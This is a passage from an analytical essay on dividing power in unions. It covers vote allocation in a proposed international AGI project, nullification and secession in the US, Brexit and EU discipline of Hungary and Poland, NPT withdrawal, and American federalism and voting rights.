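- The eight other founding members would hold 15 per cent between them. They are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- All countries that keep to the project's basic rules would share 10 per cent, half of it equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries could vote.

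Most decisions would need a simple majority. The US could make them alone, so its Banzhaf index would be 1 and every other member's would be zero. The other founders would have no more power over these decisions with 48 per cent of the votes than with 15 per cent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the aim of this arrangement as "letting the US call the shots day to day" while other countries influence a small number of important decisions.

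Those important decisions include what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release it for others to run. They would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The US could veto any of them, because the other members together have at most 48 per cent of the votes. Any four founders could also block a decision, since only five would be left.

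If every share of equity carried a vote, the US would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The eight other founders have 15 points between them, which would be just enough. If a founder of average size refused, the US would need votes from non-founding countries, which would give those countries some influence.

Companies would change how votes are shared. The proposal does not specify how to count votes when some equity carries none. The table shows each country's share of the voting equity, on the assumption that the project would ignore non-voting equity.

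| Equity that carries votes | United States | Eight other founders | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
| All except 11.5%, held by companies | 58.8% | 16.9% | 24.3% |
| All except 23%, held by companies | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |

Once companies and individuals held 22 per cent of the equity, the US would have 52 of the 78 voting points. That is exactly two thirds, so it could make even important decisions without any other country's votes. The last row assumes that companies buy the whole 23 per cent and that the 10 per cent reserved for all countries carries no votes, though the proposal is unclear about the latter. The founders would have the same shares of the vote at the start, before anyone had bought the remaining equity.

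In the last two rows, only the rule about founders would restrain the US. An important decision would pass if the US and at least five of the eight other founders agreed. The US would be decisive in 93 of 256 cases, an index of 0.36, and each other founder in 35, an index of 0.14. New Zealand would have as much power as Germany. Non-founders would have no power, even in the third row, where they hold 13 per cent of the votes.

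But the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the rule about founders and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies held enough equity, the US could decide everything alone, including amendments to the treaty. This would be a serious mistake in a real treaty, but it looks like a drafting slip, since the body of the proposal includes the rule and says that important decisions should place "meaningful constraints on US power".

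Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, avoided this problem. The US held 60.1 per cent of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Important decisions required the support of the US and of other countries holding at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. After 60 days without agreement, the share required from other countries fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, such as budgets and launches. Because other countries' votes were always required, the US could not have passed these decisions alone, however large its share became.

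The restraint on the US also depends on which decisions count as important. The draft treaty lists these decisions but does not name anyone to settle doubtful cases. If members settled those cases by an ordinary vote, the US would decide when it needed its partners' consent.

Allowing the US to make some decisions alone weakens one argument for sharing control. MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) includes a simple model in its notes, in which each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders had to conspire to seize control of the project, and their impulses were independent, the chance that all four had them would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But for any decision that the US can make alone, one leader is enough, so the chance is still 20 per cent.

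### Fixed votes and changing populations

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that votes in the project should be fixed rather than based on population, because advanced AI could let a country increase its population very quickly. It might create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take control.

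The American founders faced a similar problem when they decided whether to count enslaved people toward representation. Enslavers gained political power from people whose lives they controlled, and a government might gain power in the same way by creating digital citizens designed to support it.

Like fixed votes, requiring a minimum number of states to pass or block a law limits what a country can gain from sudden population growth. If Luxembourg registered a billion digital citizens and the EU counted them, it would have 69 per cent of the EU's population, but it would still need 14 other states to pass a law. It would also need three others to block one, because a blocking minority needs four states. Three small allies would be enough for it to block every law, so the requirement does not remove the gain entirely.

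A reader who commented on the essay by MacAskill and Hadshar raised a different difficulty, that the fastest-growing faction within a democracy could win the national election and with it the country's fixed votes in the project. Fixing the votes between countries would not prevent this, so each country would also need rules about who can become a citizen and vote.

Fixed votes also become less fair as populations change. Forethought concedes that they could eventually become "very disproportionate". This has already happened in the US Senate, without any digital citizens. The largest state once had 13 times as many people as the smallest, and now has 67 times as many.

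The proposed remedy is to make the arrangement temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat offers some encouragement because its members did renegotiate, and their new agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent from 1973. But the US gave up control of a satellite network, which other countries could eventually rival. A government that already controlled AGI would have much more to lose, and under the proposal it could veto any new terms. If it refused to agree, its partners might be unable to make it keep the promise.

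### Countries outside the founding group

The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people and would hold 67 per cent of the equity. If every country qualified for the reserved 10 per cent, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity and Barbados about 0.03 per cent. Even if this equity carried votes, each American would have roughly 240 times the voting weight of each Indian. India would have to buy more equity to join the board of governors, which is open only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment.

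MacAskill accepts that the founding group is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* by arguing that the US is probably essential to the project and would not accept less influence. On this view, India's realistic alternative is a project that the US controls alone. One vote per country would not be fair either, since it would heavily favour people in small countries.

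The defence justifies a large share for the US, but not such a small one for India. The US could keep its veto while a much larger part of the remaining 48 per cent went to countries outside the founding group. The founders would object that they are paying for the project or supplying its chips. Countries outside the group could answer that a dangerous AI system would threaten them just as much.

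According to Forethought, poorer countries refused votes weighted by economic power in the talks that shaped the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. The authority instead divides its council into chambers, including one for large investors and one for developing countries. An important decision needs two thirds of the whole council and a majority in each chamber, so either group can block it. The US wanted weighted votes and never joined.

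## Leaving, refusing and being disciplined

A government that loses an important vote may obey, refuse to obey, or leave the union. The United States established by war that a state may not leave on its own. The EU lets any member leave but cannot expel one, so it has had to find other ways to deal with governments that stay and break its rules.

### South Carolina refuses a tariff

In 1828 Congress raised import duties to protect manufacturers, most of them in the North. South Carolina's planters sold their cotton abroad and had few factories to protect, so they paid more for goods and gained little. Vice President John C. Calhoun, a South Carolinian, wrote an anonymous defence of what became known as nullification. He argued that the states had made the Constitution as parties to a contract, so each could judge whether the federal government had broken it. In his view, a state convention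 could declare a federal law void within that state, and it would stay void there unless three quarters of the states amended the Constitution to give Congress the disputed power.

James Madison objected that this would let any seven of the 24 states then in the union dictate to the other 17.

On 24 November 1832 a South Carolina convention declared the tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void in the state from the following February, and threatened secession if the federal government used force. President Andrew Jackson answered that "disunion by armed force is treason". The Force Act, which he signed on 2 March 1833, let him use the army and navy against people who resisted the collection of duties. It also let customs officers work from forts or ships in the harbour and demand cash. Importers could previously promise to pay later, and a local jury might not have enforced the promise.

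Jackson also signed a compromise tariff the same day. Calhoun and Henry Clay of Kentucky had agreed on the bill, which would bring most duties down to 20 per cent by 1842. South Carolina's convention withdrew its ordinance against the tariffs and then nullified the Force Act, which Jackson no longer needed.

South Carolina got a lower tariff, but nobody conceded that it had a right to refuse the old one. No other state joined it, and several southern legislatures condemned nullification. The lower tariff was also short-lived, since Congress raised duties again in 1842.

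States today can resist federal law more quietly than South Carolina did when it tried to stop federal officers from enforcing it. They can decline to enforce it themselves, because Congress may not commandeer their officials. About half of the states, including Colorado, have therefore been able to legalise recreational marijuana despite a federal ban. Federal agents can still make arrests, but there are too few of them to police every shop.

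### Secession and the Civil War

South Carolina left the union in December 1860, after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency, and ten other states followed by June 1861, chiefly to protect slavery. The Constitution neither allowed nor forbade secession. Secessionists argued that the states had joined freely and had never given up the right to leave. President James Buchanan, in his last months in office, thought that no state had a right to leave but that Congress had no power to make one stay.

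Lincoln rejected both positions. He said in his first inaugural address that no government had ever provided in its basic law for its own end. He also argued that a minority allowed to leave whenever it lost would soon face the same demand from a minority of its own.

The war that followed killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers, depending on the estimate, or at least 2 per cent of the population. In 1867 Congress put ten of the defeated states under military government. It let their representatives return to Congress only after the states had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws.

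The Supreme Court settled the legal question of secession after the Civil War, in *Texas v. White* (1869). Texas had sued to recover US bonds that its wartime government had sold to pay for supplies. Only a state could bring such a case directly to the Court, so the judges had to decide whether Texas was still one. Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that it had never stopped being a state, because the Constitution created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". He wrote that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states. He did not explain how they would give it, and no state has seriously tried to obtain it.

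The American union has been stable since 1865, but that is weak evidence that its terms suit every member. A state that wanted to leave would know that the last attempt led to a devastating war and failed.

### Article 50 and Brexit

The European treaties contained no procedure for leaving until the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009. Article 50 now lets any member leave without giving a reason:

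1. The government decides to leave under its own constitution and notifies the other members.
2. The EU negotiates a withdrawal agreement, which the remaining governments approve by qualified majority with the European Parliament's consent.
3. Membership ends when the agreement takes effect, or two years after the notification if there is no agreement.
4. The remaining governments can extend the two years, but only unanimously and with the leaver's consent.

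The deadline favours the EU, because a member state that leaves without an agreement immediately loses its trading rights. In 2018 the Court of Justice gave departing states some protection by ruling that a state may cancel its notification at any time before leaving.

British voters chose to leave the EU on 23 June 2016 by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the government gave notice in March 2017. Prime Minister Theresa May reached a draft agreement in November 2018, but Parliament repeatedly rejected it, and she resigned. The other EU governments extended the deadline three times. Under her successor, Boris Johnson, the UK left on 31 January 2020, though it stayed in the single market and customs union until the end of the year. The two sides concluded a trade agreement on 24 December 2020.

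Northern Ireland was the hardest problem. It shares a land border with Ireland, an EU member, and after decades of political violence neither side wanted customs posts there. Johnson agreed to keep Northern Ireland under many EU rules for goods, which meant checking goods that arrived from the rest of the UK. After 47 years of membership, the UK could not leave completely without dividing its own market. The two sides were still revising the arrangement in 2023.

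### What leaving cost

In its *Brexit analysis*, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, estimates that Brexit will reduce productivity by 4 per cent in the long run and both exports and imports by about 15 per cent. It based these figures on outside studies of typical trade agreements rather than on what later happened. Torsten Bell (2026), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Economic Growth* that the OBR had kept its estimate this year.

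Newer studies find a larger loss. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimate that by the end of 2025 Brexit had reduced output by 6 to 8 per cent and investment by 12 to 13 per cent. Economists at the European Central Bank calculated that output per person in 2021–2025 was 7.5 per cent lower than it would have been inside the EU, and they expect the gap to reach 10.3 per cent, according to Kommersant's *Выход Великобритании из ЕС сократил темпы роста ее экономики на 7,5%* (2026). They attribute more than half of the long-run loss to new trade costs, such as the cost of proving where goods were made.

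Bloom and colleagues estimated in two ways how the UK economy would have performed if the country had stayed in the EU. They compared the UK with 33 other countries, averaged by five methods, and they compared British firms that had depended heavily on the EU before the vote with firms that had not. The comparison between countries generally gives the larger loss, partly because it includes harm that spread to firms with no direct link to the EU. It may also include effects of the pandemic or of government spending.

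Julian Jessop, an economist who supported leaving, objects that one of the five averages gives the United States a weight of 61 per cent, although American growth since the pandemic has been exceptional. Al Majalla's *Brexit has deepened the UK economy’s flaws and dulled its strengths* says he has a point. British output per person grew by 3.9 per cent between 2016 and 2024, less than in France but more than in Germany. If Brexit reduced output per person by 6 to 8 per cent, it would otherwise have grown by roughly 10 to 13 per cent, far more than in either country. This is a good reason to doubt the top of the range, but it does not affect the comparison between firms, which also shows a substantial loss, so a figure between 4 and 8 per cent is reasonable.

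From outside the EU, the UK can recover only a little of what it lost by leaving. *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Springford and Spisak, 2026) finds that most of the lost trade was due to leaving the single market, in which a product approved in one country can be sold in all. In November 2026 the UK and the EU concluded talks on closer relations. The resulting deal could add 0.5 per cent to British output, according to *Brexit reset deal could give 0.5% GDP boost to UK* (Herbert, 2026).

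Many voters wanted Parliament to make their laws and decide who could settle in the country, which none of these figures measures. A voter could accept the loss in return for that.

### Why no other member followed

No other country has left, although in 2016 many people expected some to. In the European Social Survey, the share of French respondents who would vote to leave fell from 24 per cent in 2016–17 to 16 per cent in 2020–22. After losing the 2017 presidential election, Marine Le Pen, who leads the French far right, dropped her call to abandon the euro.

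The years of deadlock in London and the economic cost of Brexit probably discouraged other members from leaving. The 27 remaining governments negotiated together and refused to let the UK keep full access to the single market without accepting free movement of workers. Most other members would find leaving harder still, because 21 of them use the euro and would have to introduce a new currency. But no member state had left before 2020 either, so Brexit may only have strengthened a reluctance that already existed.

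Governments that dislike an EU policy can also remain members and obstruct it. Viktor Orbán never tried to take Hungary out of the EU, and membership gave him a veto and a claim to EU money.

### Suspending a member's vote

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union sets out what the other members can do when one abandons democracy or the rule of law. Four fifths of the other governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach, with the European Parliament's consent. All the other governments must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists before they can vote by qualified majority to suspend some of the member's rights, including its vote in the Council.

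The unanimity rule works poorly when there is more than one offender, because each can veto sanctions against the other. The Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017 over political control of its courts, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto sanctions against the other, and the Council never voted even on the first stage.

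Excluding every accused government from the vote would solve that problem, but it would also let a majority bring weak cases against several opponents at once to stop them from protecting one another.

The Polish case ended in May 2024, after a change of government, but the Hungarian one was still open in December 2026. Magyar has made closing it one of his main goals, according to Daily News Hungary. His party belongs to the EPP, the largest group in the European Parliament. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026) argues that the country no longer breaches EU values. The Socialists are slowing the attempt, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). Orbán's party sat with the EPP until 2021, so party loyalty may have influenced how the Parliament treated both men.

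The Court of Justice has meanwhile created another way to discipline member states. On 21 April 2026 it ruled against a Hungarian law that restricted what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender people. Wahl reports that this was the first time the court had found a breach of Article 2, which lists the EU's founding values. The Commission can bring such a case without any government's approval, and a state that ignores the judgment risks a fine. The court limited such findings to "manifest and particularly serious breaches". Even so, the ruling gives judges some of the power to assess a member's democracy, which governments had deliberately reserved for themselves and made subject to unanimity.

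### Withholding money from Poland and Hungary

A regulation in force since 2021 lets the Council, by qualified majority, suspend payments to a member state when breaches of the rule of law put EU money at risk. Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's long-term budget in 2020 to stop the regulation. They gave way after the other countries' leaders promised that the Commission would not use it until the Court of Justice had reviewed it. The court upheld it in February 2022. The Commission could also hold back regional funds from a state that did not respect fundamental rights, and pandemic recovery money from one that had not carried out agreed reforms.

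The EU used only these other tools against Poland, holding back up to €137 billion. The Law and Justice government abolished a chamber that had disciplined judges, but this did not satisfy the Commission. The party lost its majority in the October 2023 election. Donald Tusk's new government presented a plan to restore the courts' independence and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. The Commission released the money in February 2024.

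President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, blocked most of the plan from becoming law, and his successor has opposed it too. By then the Commission had given up its leverage. The legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, whose article Wahl summarises, argued in May 2026 that the Commission had moved too fast and should pay Hungary only for laws in use.

The Council suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funds in December 2022 over public contracts, prosecutions and conflicts of interest. The Commission also held back the rest of those funds and more than €10 billion of recovery money. Orbán's government changed some rules on the courts, including how the supreme court assigned cases to judges. In December 2023 the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023).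 The next day Orbán left the room at a summit so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine.

Many members of the European Parliament suspected a trade, and the Parliament sued. Advocate General Ćapeta proposed that the Court of Justice of the EU annul the payment decision (*Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). She argued that the Commission may not pay until the reforms are in force and working, and that it must show the state has met each condition.

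In December 2024 Orbán's government tried to address the main complaint by sending the Commission a law on conflicts of interest in the trusts that run many Hungarian universities. The Commission found the law insufficient and kept the suspension in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*.

Magyar's party won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026, enough to change the constitution. His government amended more than 100 laws, strengthened the anti-corruption authority and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reported that the Council released €4.2 billion on 13 October. Most of the other €2.1 billion originally suspended was permanently lost because Hungary had missed the deadlines for using it.

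Bonini (2026) reported in July that the EU had also approved a new €10 billion recovery plan. In late October, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen still described that money as due later in the year, according to *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Three members of the European Parliament who visited Budapest found that Hungary had largely met the conditions for the funds, though Freund (2026) added in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that it remained to be seen how the laws would work in practice.

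Withholding money therefore led the governments that had caused the problem to make limited changes, and the governments elected to replace them to make much larger ones. The EU could not have counted on either election result. Suspensions also hurt people who had no part in the breach, such as Hungarian students who lost access to the Erasmus exchange programme.

The EU also needs to judge friendly governments by the same standard as others. In July 2026 Hungary's parliament ended the president's term early and reintroduced an age limit of 70 that removed four constitutional judges. Orbán lowered the retirement age for judges in 2011, and the Court of Justice ruled against him. The two cases differ, since Magyar says he is undoing his predecessor's control of the courts, but a future government could say the same about him.

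### Easy and hard exits

A right to leave restrains the centre and makes governments more willing to join, as the formal model predicts. Germany's constitutional court cited this right when it accepted the Treaty of Lisbon.

The right to leave also makes every promise between members less reliable. Firms will not build a factory to serve a common market if a neighbour may leave it next year, and a government will not give up its own army if its allies might leave. In *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein added that members can use the threat of leaving to extract favours, and concluded that constitutions should not include a right to secede.

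The UK's experience only modestly supports this argument. Before the referendum, David Cameron obtained limits on welfare payments to new arrivals and an exemption from the goal of "ever closer union". These were small concessions for the EU's second-largest economy, probably because the other governments knew that leaving would hurt the UK more than it would hurt them.

If members cannot leave, they will want more control over what the centre decides. Joseph Weiler argued in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991) that governments insisted on a veto over new European laws in the 1960s because the Court of Justice was making European law harder to ignore. The founders of a union that is hard to leave should therefore expect members to demand vetoes, which cause delays like those in EU foreign policy.

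Some arrangements fall between banning exit and allowing it freely. Article 50 allows exit from the EU but makes it slow, and the UK agreed to pay about £30 billion towards commitments it had made as a member. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1998 that Quebec could not leave on its own, but that the rest of the country would have to negotiate if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for independence on a clear question.

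### Leaving with the technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has about 190 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may receive help with civilian nuclear power. Under Article X, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but nobody has the power to reject those reasons.

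North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 international inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two more sites. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Sunstein worried about this kind of bargaining by threat.

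The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other members disputed this but never agreed on whether it had legally left. North Korea extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had been watching and tested a bomb in October 2006. By 2025 it had about 50 warheads.

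Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in more than half a century, and some countries might never have signed without an exit clause. But one departure from this treaty can do far more damage than one from a trading union. The UK lost the access that had made membership valuable when it left the single market, whereas North Korea kept its reactor, fuel and trained scientists. A member of a treaty like this has the most to gain by leaving just when it has learned enough to build a nuclear weapon.

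In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment from a country that withdraws. A longer notice period would help if inspections continued throughout.

Taking things back would work less well for AI than for nuclear fuel. Inspectors can count fuel rods and ship them out of the country, but a government that hands over a trained AI model may have kept a copy. A treaty could instead keep the most capable models in data centres that no single member controls, so that a government leaving the treaty would not have a copy.

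## Whether dividing power between levels is just

For its first seventy years, the American union held together partly because it let the southern states keep slavery. A stable division of powers can therefore be deeply unjust, and its defenders have to show that it benefits people as well as governments.

### Madison's two arguments

In Federalist 51, James Madison wrote that Americans had divided power twice, first between the federal government and the states and then among the branches of each. He called this "a double security" for people's rights, because the two levels would control each other while each also controlled itself. A president who wanted to close hostile newspapers, for example, would face governors, judges and police chiefs who did not owe him their jobs.

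Federalist 10 deals with a different danger, a majority that abuses everyone else. Madison thought such a majority forms more easily in a small society. Debtors might win control of one state and pay their creditors in worthless paper money, but they would struggle to win control of a whole union with many competing interests.

Strong states can protect people from a president, but the centre may need to overrule states to protect people from local majorities. Madison feared local majorities enough to ask the Philadelphia convention for a federal veto over state laws, which it refused. In 1789 he proposed an amendment to stop states from violating freedom of conscience, freedom of the press or the right to a jury in criminal trials, and called it the most valuable on his list. The House passed it but the Senate did not. The Bill of Rights therefore restrained only the federal government,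 as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1833, and did not stop states from censoring newspapers.

### Communities that want different laws

Oates's argument for letting regions decide also has a moral side, because more people then live under laws they want. Suppose 60 of 100 people in North want shops to close on Sundays, but only 30 of 100 in South do. A national vote would reject Sunday closing and disappoint 90 people. If each region decides for itself, North closes its shops, South keeps them open, and only 70 people are disappointed, some of whom can move to the region whose law they prefer.

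The political theorist Jacob Levy, in *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007), doubted that real federations fit this description. Their provinces are few and large, and many exist because they are home to a distinct people, such as Quebec's French speakers. He defended such provinces as a counterweight to the centre because people who feel loyal to their province will support it against an overbearing national government, whereas hardly anyone would defend a district that officials drew for efficiency. But that loyalty can also lead a province to treat its own minorities more harshly.

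Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher, started from individuals instead of communities. In *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992) he proposed dispersing sovereignty "vertically", so that people would be citizens of several political units of different sizes, from the neighbourhood to the world, and no unit would dominate the rest. If one level mistreated its citizens, the others could check it. This extends Madison's idea of double security to levels above the national state.

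The weakness of the shops example is that it counts every wish equally. If 70 people in South voted to disenfranchise the other 30, they would still count as 70 satisfied citizens.

### What southern states did with their powers

In his 1964 book, Riker judged American federalism by who had gained from it, and concluded that the main beneficiaries were white southerners. *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2024) quotes his view that anyone who disapproved of racism in the United States "should disapprove of federalism".

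By 1860, slavery was legal in 15 states, which held nearly four million enslaved people. After the Civil War, three amendments gave the federal government new powers over the states. The Thirteenth abolished slavery, the Fourteenth required states to give everyone equal protection of the law, and the Fifteenth banned racial discrimination in voting. For a few years the federal government enforced them. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant suspended the right to challenge detention in nine South Carolina counties, and soldiers arrested hundreds of suspected members of the Ku Klux Klan.

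Enforcement soon weakened. In 1873 a white force killed at least 60 Black men at Colfax, Louisiana. Federal prosecutors convicted three of the attackers, but in 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions, partly because the Fourteenth Amendment restrained only states, not private persons. The next year, after a disputed presidential election, Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers who were protecting the last Republican governments in the South.

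Southern states then segregated schools, trains and much else, and used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but southern senators stopped all three. The Senate was protecting the states from federal encroachment, as the founders had intended, but it also denied people the protection the bills offered against lynch mobs.

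In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. When nine Black students tried to enter Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, in September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard to keep them out. He withdrew the Guard after a federal judge ordered him to stop, and a mob gathered at the school. President Dwight Eisenhower then put the Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent about 1,000 paratroopers, who escorted the students to class. Faubus closed the city's high schools the following year rather than integrate them.

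Congress banned segregation in public places in 1964. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 sent federal officials to register voters and required the places with the worst records of discrimination to obtain federal approval before changing their election rules. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens who were registered rose from about 7 per cent in 1965 to 60 per cent in 1967.

The central government can also withdraw its protection. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act still let voters challenge discriminatory rules anywhere in the country. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* explains that Congress had amended section 2 in 1982 to cover rules that left minority voters with less opportunity to elect their chosen candidates, even if the legislature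 had not intended to discriminate.

On 29 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to narrow section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) holds that a state violates section 2 only if the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional racial discrimination. Challengers must show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty cannot explain, and that another map would have met all the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones. The majority reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only deliberate discrimination, and that Congress may enforce the amendment's protection but not expand it. It also objected that the old reading had pushed states into sorting voters by race. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wrote that the decision "threatens a half-century's worth of gains in voting equality", as quoted in the Equal Justice Initiative's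 *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026).

Party and race are hard to separate in six southern states with new district maps. Nearly 78 per cent of Black voters there chose the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, according to NPR's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up* (2026). A legislature that breaks up a Black district can therefore say that it targeted voters because they were Democrats, not because they were Black.

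Louisiana removed a majority-Black district within a month of the ruling, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). After the November elections, NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) counted 60 Black members in the next House, down from 63. Retirements caused some of the decline, and high Black turnout prevented a larger one.

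### Federalism or one allocation of powers

Riker's charge is strongest against the states' power to decide who was free and who could vote. It is weaker against federalism in general, because the federal government did not always take the better side. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made federal officials send people who had escaped to free states back into slavery. It denied the accused a jury, and paid the official who heard the case $10 for sending someone into slavery but $5 for releasing them. Several northern states passed laws to obstruct it. Wisconsin's supreme court freed a man whom federal officers had arrested for helping someone escape, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 1859.

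A unitary state can also spread an injustice. South Africa's founders chose a unitary constitution in 1910. In the Cape, one of the country's four provinces, Black men could vote if they met property and education tests, but in 1936 the national parliament removed them from the common voters' roll. They might have stayed on it under a federal constitution that let each province decide who could vote.

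A better division would have left roads and schools to the states while the central government guaranteed every resident's civil status and vote. Riker could answer that this division was never possible, since slave states would not have joined a union that could free the people they enslaved. This is a serious problem for any union formed by agreement, because the governments that treat their residents worst will ask for the widest protection from central interference, and the founders may need them as members.

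### Democracy inside the American states

States run elections, including those for Congress and the presidency. *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grumbach 2022) measured how democratically they did so from 2000 to 2018, using 51 indicators of how fairly each state drew its districts, how easily people could vote, how well officials ran elections, and whether policy followed public opinion. A statistical model combined the indicators into a score, giving more weight to those that tended to move together.

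Grumbach then compared changes in the scores of states where party control changed with those in other states, to allow for national trends. Full Republican control of a state's government lowered its score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations. Close competition between the parties raised it slightly, while polarisation and changes in a state's racial make-up had little effect. Much of the decline came from the district maps and voting rules that states adopted after Republican gains in 2010. In North Carolina in 2018, Republicans won 50.3 per cent of the two-party vote for Congress and 10 of the 13 seats.

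The Washington Free Beacon's *The Myth of Measuring Democracy* criticised an earlier draft by Grumbach for treating progressive policies as democratic ones. Sixteen of the draft's 61 indicators concerned gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one side, which Republicans had recently done more than Democrats. States also lost points for requiring voters to show identification and for barring people with felony convictions from voting, though most Americans support both. Grumbach conceded that he had not solved this problem.

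The published article leaves incarceration rates out of the main score, but gerrymandering is still a large part of it. Weighting every indicator equally gave very similar results, so the statistical model probably did not create the finding, though the choice of indicators might have influenced it.

It is also unclear how much the voting rules affect election results. In *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, published by the Hoover Institution, Grimmer and Hersh argue that most have small effects because they apply to few voters, barely change turnout, or affect supporters of both parties. That is a good reason not to assume that an identification law decided an election. But a state that wrongly stops someone from voting wrongs that person even if the same candidate wins. A gerrymander can also change the winner without stopping anyone from voting.

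Rhodes (2025), in *Laboratories of democratic renewal*, built a similar score from 53 indicators for 2000 to 2022 and found that most states had improved. Fourteen improved a great deal, including Michigan, Virginia and California. One route to large gains was strong Democratic control, and another was strong unions combined with a large population of people of colour. The changes he measured correlate at 0.76 with Grumbach's. The two studies therefore mostly agree about which states rose and which fell, and Americans' political rights increasingly depend on which state they live in.

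### When states can slow an authoritarian president

State control of elections can also make it harder for a president to overturn a defeat. In January 2021 Donald Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran Georgia's elections, to "find" him 11,780 votes, and Raffensperger refused. Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2023) emphasise that the federal government cannot remove state officials like him, even in an emergency. In India, by contrast, the central government can dismiss a state's government and rule the state directly.

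*Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* reports that Republicans fully controlled only 22 states in 2020, which together held 219 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win. Trump and his allies lost 61 of their 62 lawsuits over the result, most of them in state courts.

The same study compares 105 democracies from 1974 to 2021. Democracy declined significantly in 22 per cent of the federal ones and 20 per cent of the unitary ones, so federalism made no measurable difference overall. Only four of the federal democracies declined, however, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect. Democracy survived in the United States and Brazil, where the states had substantial powers and many had leaders independent of the president. The states of Venezuela and India were weaker and easier for the ruling party to control, and the study classes both countries as having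 become autocracies.

Central institutions can also protect an election result. Brazil's national electoral court quickly confirmed that President Jair Bolsonaro had lost in 2022, which spared the country the weeks of lawsuits that followed the 2020 American election.

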